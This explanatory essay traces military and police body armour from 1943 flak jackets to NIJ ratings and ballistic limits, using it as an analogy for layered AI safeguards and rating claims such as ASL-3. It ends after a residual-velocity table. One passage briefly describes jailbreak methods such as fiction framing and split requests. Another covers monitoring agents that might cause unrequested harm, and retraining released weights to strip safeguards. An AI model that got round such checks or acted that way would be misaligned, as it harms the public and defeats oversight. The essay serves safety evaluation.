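# Flak Jackets, Soft Body Armour and Rifle Plates as a Guide to Layered AI Safeguards

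## From the flak jacket to soft vests and rifle plates

A flak jacket is a military vest made to stop fragments from exploding shells. American bomber crews first wore one in 1943, and soldiers wore later versions until the end of the century. Soft armour is a flexible vest made of many fabric sheets, called plies, usually of Kevlar. It stops handgun bullets, and police officers wear it under their shirts. A rigid plate is a hard insert, usually ceramic with a fibre backing, that stops rifle bullets. People often call all of these "bulletproof vests", but the flak jacket was not made to stop bullets and soft armour does not stop all of them.

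Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use several safeguards, meaning measures to keep a model from causing or enabling harm, and no safeguard now in use stops everything. Armour designers have worked with imperfect protection for eighty years, often in layers, and surgeons and testers recorded what got through. This experience could help guide AI developers, but the comparison is only as reliable as the history behind it, and the short version of that history contains mistakes.

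### Steel vests for bomber crews

"Flak" is a contraction of the German word for an anti-aircraft gun. The shells burst near an aircraft and sprayed it with metal, and much of what hit the crew was slow compared with a bullet. *Bomber Crew Protection*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, cites a 1942 study in which relatively slow projectiles, including deflected flak fragments and shattered pieces of the aircraft, caused 70 per cent of bomber-crew wounds. *Getting Medieval*, in Air & Space Magazine, credits the count to Colonel Malcolm Grow, surgeon of the US Eighth Air Force, which flew its bombers from England. Imperial War Museums gives the same 70 per cent as a share of the men killed or wounded. That broader claim is probably less reliable, because a surgeon could examine the men who came home but mostly not those who went down with their aircraft.

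Grow concluded that light armour would stop many of these wounds. More armour on the aircraft would have made it too heavy, but a bomber crewman moved little in flight and could carry some weight himself. The British Wilkinson Sword Company made the suits. A wartime report in Time called them an anachronism and noted that the same swordmaker had developed a suit of light strips in the First World War.

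In March 1943 Grow delivered twelve suits for a combat trial, according to the Air Force historian Kevin Hymel in *This Month in AFMS History*. The trial went well, the Eighth Air Force's commander approved procurement, and by 1 January 1944 manufacturers had produced 13,500. That was enough for every crewman in the heavy bomber groups, according to the Air Force Medical Service's *Creation of the first Central Medical Establishment in World War II*. By the end of the war American factories had made more than 300,000 of the standard vest, the M1, and nearly 100,000 of a version for pilots. Garamone (1999), in *New Lightweight Body Armor Developed*, dates the first issue to 1942. Hymel gives a month and a count of suits, so 1943 is the better date, and 1942 may be the year of the wound study.

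Designers matched the armour to each crew position. Pilots and copilots sat in armoured seats, so their vests had no armour in the back. Gunners in the cramped ball turret under the fuselage wore a different apron from waist gunners, who stood. Pulling a red strap released the whole outfit if the crew had to bail out. Wounds fell sharply once crews wore the armour. It was designed to stop fragments, since infantry rifles were little threat at 25,000 feet.

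### Steel or nylon?

Official American sources disagree about what these jackets contained. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), which publishes the American standard for police armour, wrongly describes the flak jacket of the Second World War as "constructed of ballistic nylon" in its *Selection and Application Guide to Personal Body Armor* (2001).

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force displays one of the original plates, a square of manganese steel 1 mm thick, and explains that overlapping squares sewn into the fabric gave the armour some flexibility. The vest at Imperial War Museums also has metal plates, in separate panels under heavy brown cloth. *Body Armor for Aircrewmen* (Barron, Alesi and Park, 1969), from the Army's own laboratory, likewise describes the wartime flyer's vest as overlapping manganese steel plates in a cloth carrier, weighing 17 pounds 6 ounces, and distinguishes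 it from the nylon vest of the Korean War. NIJ seems to have confused the two, an easy mistake because soldiers called both of them flak jackets. The steel vest was more like a medieval garment than a modern one. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York advised on a late-war model, the M6, whose design followed a brigandine (a cloth coat lined with small plates) from about 1400.

### Lighter vests for the same fragments

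The Army at first refused to give ground troops armour because a man on foot could not carry as much weight as a seated gunner. Late in the war its engineers produced a lighter vest, the M-12, with aluminium plates and nylon fabric, but the fighting ended before they could test it in the field. When the Korean War began in 1950, the Army had nothing better, so it sent the M-12 as a stopgap.

The Korean War led to two new vests. The Army and the Marine Corps jointly developed the M-1951, which combined nylon with Doron, a laminate of glass-fibre cloth and resin named after General Georges Doriot, who had headed the Army office that developed it. Time had reported in *Plastic Armor* that such laminates were tougher than steel, pound for pound, and effective against shrapnel, "though not proof against a direct bullet hit". The Army's M-1952A had no plates and used twelve plies of nylon. Its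 successor in Vietnam, the M-69, was nearly the same vest with a stiff collar.

Within ten years the flak jacket had gone from steel to aluminium to fibreglass to plain fabric and lost half its weight, but its purpose had not changed. In Vietnam, where rifle wounds were more common, infantrymen on patrol seldom wore it because it was bulky and trapped heat. Troops in fixed positions and unarmoured convoys used it more.

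### Ceramic plates for helicopter crews

Helicopters brought American airmen back within rifle range. The first Army aircrews in Vietnam had only vests designed to stop fragments. Pilots laid spare vests in the aircraft's nose bubble, and gunners and crew chiefs sat on others. Barron and colleagues judged these precautions inadequate against small-arms fire, which penetrates more than fragments do.

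An Army survey team visited in 1962, and engineers then designed a 17.5-pound Doron shield for the pilot to hold in front of his chest. It came with thin metal plates for the sides and rear of the aircraft, meant to tip an incoming bullet so that more of its surface hit the shield. That same year, American industry introduced a better material, made of aluminium oxide ceramic on a fibreglass backing. The ceramic breaks up the bullet and the backing holds the pieces. The material weighed about half as much as earlier armour for the purpose, and Barron and colleagues called it the first practical armour material able to defeat .30-calibre armour-piercing bullets at close range.

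Pilots disliked the early ceramic chest protectors, which rested on their thighs, and preferred to risk being shot. A team that toured the Army's aviation units in early 1965 found no pilot or copilot using one as intended. The team had the protectors cut down by three inches to fit a wearable cloth carrier, and by that summer manufacturers could make the ceramic in a single curved piece instead of a mosaic of tiles with weak joints. The plates also threw off splinters when hit, so some crews wore an ordinary flak jacket over them to catch the debris.

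Infantrymen got almost none of this. In 1968 the Army developed a vest that joined nylon felt to front and back plates. Each vest weighed about twenty pounds and cost about $800, compared with $35 for the M-69. A few reached Vietnam before the Army cancelled the programme in early 1970.

### Kevlar for the police

Police officers faced a different weapon, the handgun. According to *The Medical Assessment of a New Soft Body Armor*, it was the weapon most often used in assaults on police. The number of American officers killed each year rose from 57 in 1966 to 129 in 1971, and handguns accounted for most of the homicides. Between 1964 and 1974, handguns of .38 calibre or smaller made up more than 85 per cent of the weapons that police confiscated nationwide.

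NIJ's predecessor, the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice, therefore had a fairly narrow target when it paid for the development of a police vest in the early 1970s. It decided which weapons the vest should protect against and chose a suitable material, Kevlar, which DuPont had developed to replace the steel belts in car tyres. By 1973 designers at an Army arsenal had a seven-ply vest ready for field trials, and in 1975 police in fifteen cities began a large trial of the vests. The common threat was a .38 bullet at 800 feet per second. A defence's rated threat is the attack that its makers have specified and tested it to stop, which for a vest includes the type of bullet and its speed.

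Officers also had to be willing to wear the armour all day. The National Institute of Justice advised departments against buying more protection than they realistically needed, since officers were more likely to leave heavier armour in the locker.

### What replaced what

The flak jacket was meant to stop fragments rather than bullets, and the Army kept using it after soft bulletproof vests became available. Kevlar police vests were on sale by the mid-1970s. When the Army adopted Kevlar in 1983, it used the material to make another flak jacket, the vest of the Personnel Armor System for Ground Troops (PASGT). This vest weighed slightly more than the M-69, but it fitted better and gave better protection against fragments. American soldiers wore it in Grenada, Panama and the Gulf War.

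The police vest and the PASGT vest used the same fibre for different purposes, but neither protected against rifle fire. The Army went back to ceramic for that protection. In the early 1990s it gave its Rangers a Kevlar vest with an eight-pound plate over the chest, which they wore in the Battle of Mogadishu in 1993. In 1996 it fielded an overvest with front and back plates to wear over the PASGT vest, though it bought fewer than 4,000.

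Interceptor Body Armor, introduced in 1999, combined the two lines of development. Its Kevlar vest stopped fragments and 9 mm pistol bullets, and two ceramic plates in pockets added protection against 7.62 mm rifle bullets. The Army's project director told Garamone that the vest alone was enough for a peacekeeping patrol expecting little opposition, and that soldiers could add the plates for more serious missions. But when the Iraq war began in 2003, the Army was issuing only one set of plates for every three vests, because a set cost $712. The regional command did not direct until October that everyone in its theatre should have both vest and plates.

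| US military armour | Introduced | Main materials | Weight | Intended to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyer's Vest M1 | 1943 | Manganese steel plates in cloth | 17 lb 6 oz | Shell fragments |
| M-12 | 1945, used in Korea | Aluminium plates, nylon | 12 lb 3 oz | Fragments |
| M-1951 | 1951 | Nylon, Doron | Just under 8 lb | Fragments |
| M-1952A | 1952 | Twelve plies of nylon | 8.5 lb | Fragments |
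| Aircrew plates, improved version | 1966 | Ceramic on fibreglass | 28.5 lb | .30-calibre armour-piercing bullets |
| PASGT vest | 1983 | Kevlar | 9 lb | Fragments |
| PASGT vest with plate overvest | 1996 | Kevlar, boron carbide ceramic | 21 to 25 lb | Fragments, 7.62 mm rifle bullets |
| Interceptor, vest only | 1999 | Kevlar | 8.4 lb | Fragments, 9 mm pistol bullets |
| Interceptor with two plates | 1999 | Kevlar, boron carbide ceramic | 16.4 lb | The same, and 7.62 mm rifle bullets |

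The American army eventually replaced its pure fragment vest with soft armour that could stop a pistol bullet, about 25 years after the police had such armour. The Army has also removed a layer. In 2010 it introduced a carrier that held rifle plates but had no soft fragment protection, mainly for troops in the Afghan mountains, where wearing ten pounds less was worth the added exposure.

### The safeguards around an AI model

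The AI systems here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and the agents that write software or do tasks online. A model learns from an enormous body of text and is then trained further to act as an assistant. Developers can place a safeguard at almost any point between the original text and the finished answer, for example to stop a model from helping someone make a nerve agent.

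Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the training data, using software to remove documents on the dangerous subject before the model learns from them. If the filter works, the model can reveal little about the subject, however cleverly someone asks. But the filter will miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones, and a capable model may still infer some of the missing information from the ordinary chemistry it learned.

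Refusal training comes later. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for declining, until it refuses similar requests on its own. The harmful knowledge may well remain in the model after this training. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or splitting it into several harmless-looking questions.

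Classifiers are programs separate from the model, often smaller AI models, that sort text into permitted and forbidden. An input classifier checks the person's message before the model answers it. An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing, and can cut it off. The developer has to choose how strict to make them, and a stricter setting meant to block someone planning a poisoning will also block more chemistry students.

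In monitoring, software or staff search records of use over time for patterns that no single message reveals, such as one account asking for the steps of a synthesis over several weeks. The company can then close the account. With agents, a monitor may also read the model's actions and written reasoning, and stop the work or call in a person. This is partly because the model itself may do something harmful that nobody asked for.

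Access limits restrict who can use a model and what the model can reach. A company may offer its most capable system only to customers it has vetted, or run an agent on a sealed-off computer with no access to passwords or the internet. It may also keep secret the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines without the company's classifiers or monitoring. The effects of filtering and refusal training remain in the weights, though a determined user can undo some of them with further training.

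Most large developers use several of these measures together so that one can fail without causing harm. Engineers call this practice defence in depth.

The usual lesson from armour is that no single material stops everything, so defenders should wear more than one. Each layer should be tested against a named threat, and if one layer fails, enough protection should remain to prevent a disaster. On this view, AI developers should also layer imperfect safeguards and find out how each one fails before releasing a model.

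## Failing outside the rated threat and failing within it

When a bullet goes through a vest, the vest may or may not be defective. Suppose a police officer wears soft armour rated for a .38 bullet at 800 feet per second. If a rifle bullet goes through it, the vest has failed outside its rating, and a better-made vest of the same type would have done no better. If a .38 bullet at 800 feet per second goes through it, the vest has failed within its rating, and the department should take every vest like it out of service. An officer might also misjudge the rating and walk towards a rifle, believing the vest will stop its bullets, and better information would do more to prevent that mistake than better armour.

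The flak jacket mostly failed outside its rating. Where soldiers took it for a bulletproof vest, they misjudged the rating as well.

A useful rating includes the expected result as well as the attack. For the vests in its 1975 police trial, the National Institute of Justice set a 95 per cent probability of surviving a .38 bullet at 800 feet per second, and at most a 10 per cent probability of needing surgery. One death from such a bullet would therefore not have proved the vests defective, though several might have.

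Failure within the rating can be hard to establish. The Interceptor vest was supposed to stop a 9 mm pistol bullet, but a 2005 news article alleged that some vests issued to Marines did not. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marines insist vests offer designed protection* (2005), the Corps rejected the allegation but recalled 5,277 vests to remove doubts. Police vests made of Zylon, a fibre that weakened in use, are a clearer case.

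### What the flak jacket stopped

The National Institute of Justice judged the flak jacket of the Second World War "ineffective against most pistol and rifle threats". The trade writer Kayser, in *From Flak Jackets to RF3*, writes that it was never meant to stop a bullet. That may be slightly too strong. Fragments were plainly the main concern, but in one often repeated account, Colonel Grow asked the Wilkinson Sword Company for a vest that would stop a .45 pistol bullet at close range.

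The claims for the Korean War vests are more specific, and they conflict. The official Marine Corps history, *U.S. Marine Operations in Korea, 1950-1953, Volume 4* (Montross, Kuokka and Hicks, 1962), quotes a description of the vest that Marines tested in the summer of 1951. By that description, the vest would stop a .45 bullet from a pistol or a Thompson submachine gun, every fragment of an American hand grenade at three feet, 75 per cent of the fragments of an 81 mm mortar shell at ten feet, and a full bayonet thrust. The Marines warned wearers of the production model, the M-1951, not to rely on it against rifles and machine guns, whose bullets it could stop only after a long flight had slowed them considerably.

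The Marines described the M-1951 as protecting against "burp gun" bullets that left the muzzle at less than 1,000 feet per second. "Burp gun" was the American nickname for the submachine guns that Chinese and North Korean troops carried. But the usual burp gun fired the Soviet 7.62 mm Tokarev pistol cartridge, whose bullet leaves a submachine gun at about 1,600 feet per second. Some later writers nevertheless claim that the M-1951 could stop a Tokarev bullet at the muzzle.

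The .45 claim is much easier to believe, because a .45 bullet is wide and travels at only about 860 feet per second. In wartime tests, according to Montross and colleagues, Doron an eighth of an inch thick stopped a submachine-gun bullet with a muzzle velocity of 1,150 feet per second at a range of eight yards. That result leaves a comfortable margin over the .45 but none over the Tokarev. The Australian War Memorial's *M-1951 armoured vest* credits the vest with stopping "pistol bullets", which is true of some pistols but could have got a Marine killed if he relied on it at close range against a burp gun, which fired the Tokarev round.

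Field results are roughly what we would expect from these figures. In 1952 an Army team studied a nylon vest, the T-52-1, worn by front-line troops in Korea. The vest stopped 75.7 per cent of the fragments that hit it and 24.4 per cent of the small-arms projectiles. The bullets it stopped were probably slow pistol rounds and rifle rounds near the end of their flight.

The Marines sent their first 500 M-1951 vests to Korea early in 1952. Of the first nine wearers to be hit, one died when a 120 mm mortar round landed in his lap. The other eight had wounds only where the vest did not cover them. An 82 mm shell burst fifteen feet in front of one private and left about 45 holes in his vest. Fifteen of the fragments were large enough to have killed him, and none got through.

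McGrew credited the vest with saving 23 men from death, reducing severe wounds to superficial ones in 29, and preventing superficial wounds in 31. Medical officers confirmed the cases, but each depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the vest, and McGrew could not compare the wearers with unprotected Marines in the same action. His estimate that general use might cut battle casualties by as much as 30 per cent was therefore an informed guess. The Army's medical statistics could not settle the matter either. According to the Korean War Educator's *Lethality of Weapons and Location of Wounds*, they showed no clear shift of wounds away from the chest and abdomen, and for more than half of the men killed in Army divisions, nobody had recorded the weapon or the part of the body hit.

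The same statistics do show that the vest arrived at a good time. Before truce talks began in July 1951, bullets caused about 40 per cent of wounds. From October 1951 until the end of the war, when the front hardly moved and both sides shelled each other's trenches, bullets caused 11.2 per cent. McGrew's vests reached Korea in February 1952. If the Marines had worn them in the retreats of the first winter, far more of what hit them would have been outside the vests' rating. Across the war, bullets caused 46 per cent of the wounds that Army divisions suffered in withdrawals, more than fragments did. A change in the attacks can make an unchanged defence look much better or worse.

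### Wearers who misjudged the rating

There is only thin evidence from Korea that soldiers commonly mistook the flak jacket for a bulletproof vest, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Lieutenant Commander Frederick Lewis, who ran the 1951 field test, faced troops who had learned to distrust the phrase "bullet-proof vest". Montross and colleagues write that it put the wearer in a class with the buyer of a gold brick, meaning the victim of a well-known swindle.

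*Armored Shorts*, a Time article from the Korean War years, reported that American troops were nearly as invulnerable as fourteenth-century knights, in vests that could deflect almost any small missile "except high velocity bullets". That exception covered every infantry rifle in Korea, so a reader who remembered the comparison to knights but forgot the exception would have greatly overestimated what the vests were rated to stop.

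People also underestimate armour. In a 1987 DuPont survey, 65 per cent of police officers owned a vest but only 15 to 20 per cent used it. The main reasons were weight and discomfort, which are fair complaints. But according to the National Institute of Justice, some officers wrongly believed that the blow from a stopped bullet would kill them anyway. They too had misjudged the rating, so they went without a working defence.

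### How threats outgrow a rating

Late in the nineteenth century the American military looked into soft armour made of silk, and Congress took an interest after an assassin shot President McKinley in 1901. Each garment cost $80, about $1,500 in 2001 dollars, and worked against bullets travelling at 400 feet per second or less. That was enough for the previous generation of pistols, but new handgun ammunition was already exceeding 600 feet per second.

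Kevlar vests had a similar problem with a smaller gap. Their designers had concentrated on the .38 and the .22, then the commonest threats. The National Institute of Justice reproduces FBI figures on the handguns that killed police officers between 1985 and 1999:

| Handgun | Officers killed, 1985 | 1991 | 1994 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .38 calibre | 17 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| .357 Magnum | 15 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
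| 9 mm | 3 | 12 | 26 | 12 |
| .40 calibre | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In 1991 the 9 mm overtook the .38 in the number of officers killed. These counts include officers who may have had no vest or been shot somewhere it did not cover, possibly many of them, so they don't measure how often bullets went through vests. They do show which weapons vests had to protect against. A typical 9 mm bullet travels at about 1,140 feet per second, a third faster than a .38, and a vest that only just met the original specification would have had little safety margin against it.

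Criminals may have adopted the 9 mm because semiautomatic pistols were replacing revolvers generally, rather than to defeat vests. A rating can go out of date as easily through a general change in weapons as through deliberate attempts to defeat armour. For this reason, NIJ advised departments to review their own weapons and those of local criminals periodically, and to consider better armour if either had become more dangerous.

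Some threats differ in kind as well as in strength. A prison officer is more likely to face a knife or an ice pick than a gun, and a concealable vest that stops bullets may let a blade through. NIJ's older standard covered only bullets, so even a high rating did not show whether a vest would stop a blade. In 2000 NIJ introduced a separate standard for stab resistance, with one class for manufactured blades and another for the improvised spikes that prisoners sharpen on concrete.

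However, a vest can also protect against hazards it was not rated for. By January 2001 advocates credited body armour with saving 2,500 American officers from death or serious injury, and 42 per cent of those cases were accidents such as car crashes. This protection is welcome, but a department cannot plan on it because nobody has measured it.

### The American threat classes

Bullets vary continuously in weight, shape, hardness and speed, and no laboratory can test a vest against all of them. NIJ therefore sorts armour into a few classes, six in its 2001 guide, and specifies particular bullets and speeds for each. The 2008 standard, 0101.06, kept the older Roman numerals, with Levels II and IIIA for handguns and Levels III and IV for rifles. In November 2023 NIJ published its successor, 0101.07, which uses the more readable labels HG for handgun and RF for rifle.

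| Class in the 2008 standard | Class in the 2023 standard | Test bullets for the 2023 class |
|---|---|---|
| II | HG1 | 9 mm, .357 Magnum |
| IIIA | HG2 | Faster 9 mm, .44 Magnum |
| III | RF1 | 7.62 mm NATO, the AK-47's 7.62 mm, 5.56 mm M193 |
| None | RF2 | The RF1 bullets and the 5.56 mm M855 |
| IV | RF3 | .30-06 M2 armour-piercing |

RF2 is the most instructive addition. For years manufacturers had sold plates as "Level III+", a label that, as Kayser explains, had no consistent test behind it. Buyers wanted these plates because of bullets like the M855, a small, steel-tipped rifle bullet. The M855 carries about half the energy of the 7.62 mm NATO bullet used in the old Level III test, yet some plates that stop the NATO bullet let the M855 through, and buyers had no official way to tell which plates would.

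The 2023 revision also moved the list of test bullets into a separate standard, 0123.00, so NIJ can add a bullet when criminals start using it without rewriting the whole test method. The method covers how to mount the armour, shoot it and measure the result, all of which go out of date more slowly than ammunition does. However, a class name such as "HG2" means little without a date, because it refers to the bullets that were on the list when the laboratory tested the armour.

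Certification lags behind both documents. According to Kayser, as of 2026 NIJ had listed no products as compliant with 0101.07, and agencies still bought from the list for the 2008 standard. A seller can already describe a plate as "RF3", and a customer could easily assume that NIJ has certified it at that level, which NIJ has not yet done for any plate.

### What the rating of an AI safeguard would have to name

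A developer's claim that a model resists jailbreaks is about as informative as a shop's claim that a vest is bulletproof. A rating for an AI safeguard would have to specify the attacker, since a bored teenager and a trained chemist will try different things. It would also have to specify the attacker's access, including whether they can only type into a chat window or can also retrain the model or hold a copy of its weights. It would need some measure of effort, such as hours of work or number of attempts, because a filter that stops the first hundred attempts may not stop the ten-thousandth. Finally, it would have to define the harm precisely enough that two people could agree whether it had happened.

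For example, a developer might claim that someone with an undergraduate degree in biology, using the public chat service for a hundred hours, has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting usable instructions for making a listed pathogen. A tester could check this claim. The claim covers only this threat, so if a professional virologist got the instructions in an afternoon, the safeguard would have failed outside its rating.

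Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has partly done this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One half of the standard, as it stood then, covered theft of the model's weights by criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and government hacking programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover government programmes that single out Anthropic, or the few private groups with comparable resources. Earlier that May, Anthropic had also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could ask for, access to the systems that process the weights.

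The other half of ASL-3 dealt with misuse by customers, and its scope was narrower still. It aimed to stop the model from giving extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A customer who used Claude to write a fraudulent email would have got past other Anthropic safeguards, but ASL-3 would not have failed.

Anthropic left the most capable governments out of the threats ASL-3 covers, arguing that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That is reasonable for harm done by those governments themselves. But weights are easy to copy, and a government that stole them could lose them or pass them on to a group that would benefit a great deal, so the exclusion is only safe if the thief keeps them secure. Anthropic would still have lost control of the weights if a foreign intelligence service stole them, even though it could fairly answer that ASL-3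 had never promised to prevent this.

ASL-3 was also vaguer about effort than about attackers. The policy called for safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, but it didn't define "persistent" with a figure like 800 feet per second. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak that took a skilled team three weeks was a failure within the rating. An outsider who hears only that a model has "Level 3" protection may well assume that it covers fraud, hacking and foreign spies, just as a soldier might assume that a vest stops rifle rounds.

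Threats can outgrow an AI safeguard faster than they outgrew silk armour, partly because the danger comes from the developer's own product. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data, and this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90 per cent to 80 per cent. If the company's previous model scored 30 per cent without any such filtering, the new model still scores 50 points higher than the old one.

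In this invented case, the filtering lowers the new model's score by 10 points. Without it, the model would have gained 60 points over its predecessor, so the filtering cancels only a sixth of the gain. A customer who judged the release by its safeguard would think it safer than the last one, but judged by what the model can do on this test, it is much more dangerous.

A test score of 80 per cent is neither a rating nor the probability of a successful attack. The remaining skills might be ones that any competent hacker already has, or the missing 10 points might include the techniques that matter most. Outsiders could not tell which unless the company said whom it hoped to stop and from doing what. If it then published the weights, its claim would have to assume much greater access, because users could train the model on the material the company had removed.

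New uses can make a rating obsolete even when the model stays the same. A classifier that checks chat messages for dangerous requests may work well for a year, then be of little use once customers start running the model as an agent. The harmful step is then a command to another computer, and no message looks suspicious. This is more like the knife a prison officer faces than a faster bullet, and a stricter setting on the same classifier would not stop it.

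NIJ's separate list of bullets seems a sensible model here. Testers could keep a stable method for attacking safeguards and a dated list of attacks and uses to test with it, so that a developer's claim always referred to a particular edition of the list. They would have to revise the list far more often than NIJ does, because the large AI developers release new models every few months, while fifteen years passed between NIJ's last two standards.

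## Graceful degradation and sudden failure in fabric, ceramic and AI safeguards

A rating specifies the attacks a defence should stop, but real attacks can fall outside it. If a bullet arrives slightly faster than a vest is rated for, the wearer might get a bad bruise, a shallow wound or a hole in the liver. The outcome depends on how protection falls off beyond the limit, which can differ greatly between two defences with the same rating.

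### What graceful degradation means

A safeguard degrades gracefully when it loses protection in proportion to the stress or damage. In a brittle failure, it loses nearly all its protection once a limit is passed. A run-flat tyre degrades gracefully because the driver can still go some distance at reduced speed after a puncture, while a tyre bursting on the motorway is a brittle failure.

Graceful degradation is easy to confuse with robustness, redundancy and fail-safe design. A tyre with a tread too thick for a nail to pierce is robust because it withstands more stress before anything goes wrong, but it may still burst when something does. A spare tyre provides redundancy, so the first puncture only delays the driver, but a second leaves them stranded. Fail-safe design makes the expected failure of a part harmless. For example, a train's air brakes clamp on when the air line breaks.

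Body armour can rarely be designed to fail safely, because a vest cannot let a bullet in harmlessly. AI developers can design for safe failure by setting a chat service to withhold every answer while a classifier is not working, which annoys customers but does not help an attacker.

Graceful degradation isn't always worth having. Most police officers are better off with a vest that stops everything up to 1,500 feet per second and nothing faster than with one whose protection declines steadily from 500 feet per second.

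### How fabric catches a bullet

When a pistol bullet hits soft armour, it stretches the yarns under its tip. The tension travels outwards along the fibres more than ten times as fast as the bullet is moving, so the bullet is soon pulling on a patch of cloth much wider than itself. Yarns that cross the stretched ones take some of the load, and the fabric bulges backwards like a tent.

Meanwhile the nose of the bullet flattens against the cloth, because most pistol bullets are soft lead, often in a thin copper jacket. The wider bullet pushes on more yarns, so each yarn carries less of the load. The first few plies may still break, but they slow and flatten the bullet, which reduces the load on the ply behind them. If the vest works, the bullet stops partway through, after breaking only the outer plies.

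Fabric degrades gracefully within its own thickness. A bullet can pierce several plies of a vest and leave the wearer with no more than a bruise.

Rifle bullets disrupt nearly every step of this process. They travel two or three times as fast as handgun bullets, so they break the yarns under the nose before the pull has spread far. They are narrow and pointed, and those with a steel core hardly flatten. A knife is slow, but its point slips between the yarns and its edge cuts them.

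### How ceramic breaks one

A ceramic plate breaks the bullet before the layer behind it catches the pieces. The idea predates the plates used in Vietnam. In 1945 a US Navy commander, A. P. Webster, laid ordinary plate glass over Doron, the glass-fibre laminate later used in the Marines' Korean War vest, and found that the combination stopped .30-calibre rifle bullets at much less weight than steel.

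Barron and colleagues describe what happens when a bullet hits an aircrew plate of the 1960s. An ordinary rifle bullet shatters on the ceramic into fine particles, which spray back out of the crater. An armour-piercing bullet loses its jacket, and the rest breaks into pieces. The backing then catches whatever is still moving forwards. It may show no damage afterwards, or it may bulge or separate into layers.

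The ceramic breaks too, as its designers intended. Ceramic and backing do different jobs, unlike the plies of a vest, which all do the same job. The backing made up roughly a third of the plate's weight and could not have stopped an intact rifle bullet, while bare ceramic would have let fragments of the bullet and plate reach the wearer. Together they stopped the bullet at a much lower weight than either material could alone.

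### Later hits, dropped plates and the blow behind the armour

Barron and colleagues measured the damage one bullet did to a plate. The bullet knocked out all the ceramic in a circle about an inch across. The ceramic around that hole cracked but stayed in place, within a circle of about four inches, and some cracks ran further.

A second bullet that hit the one-inch hole would meet only the backing and would probably go through. But on a plate of ten inches by twelve, a common size today, the whole four-inch circle covers only about a tenth of the area. Whether a defence is graceful or brittle therefore depends on the scale considered, since the ceramic fails suddenly at the point of impact while the plate loses its protection a patch at a time.

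The earlier plates, made of separate tiles, show how hard it is to improve on this. The tiles limited the damage from the first bullet by keeping a crack from running across the whole plate. But the joints between them added weak points, which a bullet could penetrate at speeds several hundred feet per second lower than elsewhere on the plate.

Fabric withstands repeated hits better than ceramic, provided they land some distance apart. A bullet that strikes close to an earlier one meets broken plies and yarns pulled out of place. Because each yarn runs across the vest, some of the disturbance extends beyond the visible hole.

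A ceramic plate can also crack if a soldier drops it on concrete. The cover may hide the crack, and he will go on trusting the plate. A fine crack may make little difference to how well the plate stops the next bullet, but it may matter a lot if the bullet hits the crack. Dropping does not damage fabric. Under the 2008 American standard, testers drop hard plates before shooting them, so that designs too fragile for ordinary handling fail in the laboratory.

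When armour stops a bullet, the fabric still bulges inward and hits the body, which can break ribs or, less often, damage the organs behind them. Testers measure this by mounting the armour on a block of clay, shooting it and recording the depth of the dent, called the backface deformation. The American limit is 44 mm. Army researchers derived that figure in the 1970s mainly from shots at armoured goats, so it is not a precise boundary between safe and fatal blows.

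The designers of the helicopter plates had a similar worry. In 1963, according to Barron and colleagues, they feared that a .30-calibre bullet could badly injure a pilot through armour it had failed to pierce. An Army laboratory tested the material and concluded that the impact would not be a serious problem. Fragments of shattered bullets turned out to be a more common one. Among 72 aircrew casualties in Vietnam between July 1966 and June 1967, 30 per cent had wounds from such fragments, and some airmen lost an eye to pieces that bounced off the aircraft or off body armour.

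Armour can stop a bullet and still leave the wearer injured. The injuries get gradually worse as bullets get faster, then much worse when one goes through.

### The speed at which half the bullets get through

Vests have no exact speed at which they switch from stopping every bullet to stopping none, because yarns vary, bullets tilt, and some shots land on a seam. If testers fire the same type of bullet at many speeds and plot the share that goes through against speed, they get an S-shaped curve that stays close to zero at low speeds, climbs steeply, and flattens out near 100 per cent.

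V50 is the speed at which a given bullet has an even chance of penetrating the armour. Testers usually estimate it by varying the powder charge, then averaging the speeds of the fastest bullets that the armour stopped and an equal number of the slowest that it did not. V50 is useful for comparing materials, but a vest whose V50 equalled its rated speed would fail half the time at that speed. Makers therefore need the rated speed to be far enough below V50 that penetration is very unlikely.

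V50, the speed at which half of bullets get through a vest, does not measure how steeply the risk falls at lower speeds. Suppose two vests both have a V50 of 1,500 feet per second and their penetration curves follow the normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 25 feet per second for the first vest and 75 for the second. At 1,400 feet per second, about three bullets in 100,000 get through the first vest, and about one in eleven gets through the second.

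Whether a vest degrades gracefully depends on what a bullet can still do after getting through it. The second vest's gentler curve therefore doesn't make it the more graceful of the two. Even when a vest stops only half the bullets, each bullet is either stopped or gets through.

### What a bullet has left

A simple formula gives a first answer:

v_r = √(v² − v_L²)

Here v is the bullet's impact speed, v_L is the ballistic limit, and v_r is the residual speed at which the bullet leaves the back of the armour. The formula assumes that the armour takes the same amount of energy from every bullet that goes through, equal to the energy of a bullet travelling at the ballistic limit. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the squares subtract.

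Recht and Ipson published this result in *Ballistic Perforation Dynamics* (1963), with an extra factor for blunt projectiles that punch out a plug of metal and push it ahead of them. Lambert and Jonas, at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, proposed a more general version in 1976 with constants that testers can fit to their data. Both works dealt mainly with metal plates, so the formula is only a rough guide for fabric.

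Suppose a vest has a limit of 1,000 feet per second for some pistol bullet. The share of energy the bullet keeps is 1 − (v_L/v)², which gives the following:

| Speed at impact (ft/s) | Speed on leaving the vest (ft/s) | Share of energy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,020 | 201 | 4% |
| 1,100 | 458 | 17% |
| 1,500 | 1,118 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 1,732 | 75% |

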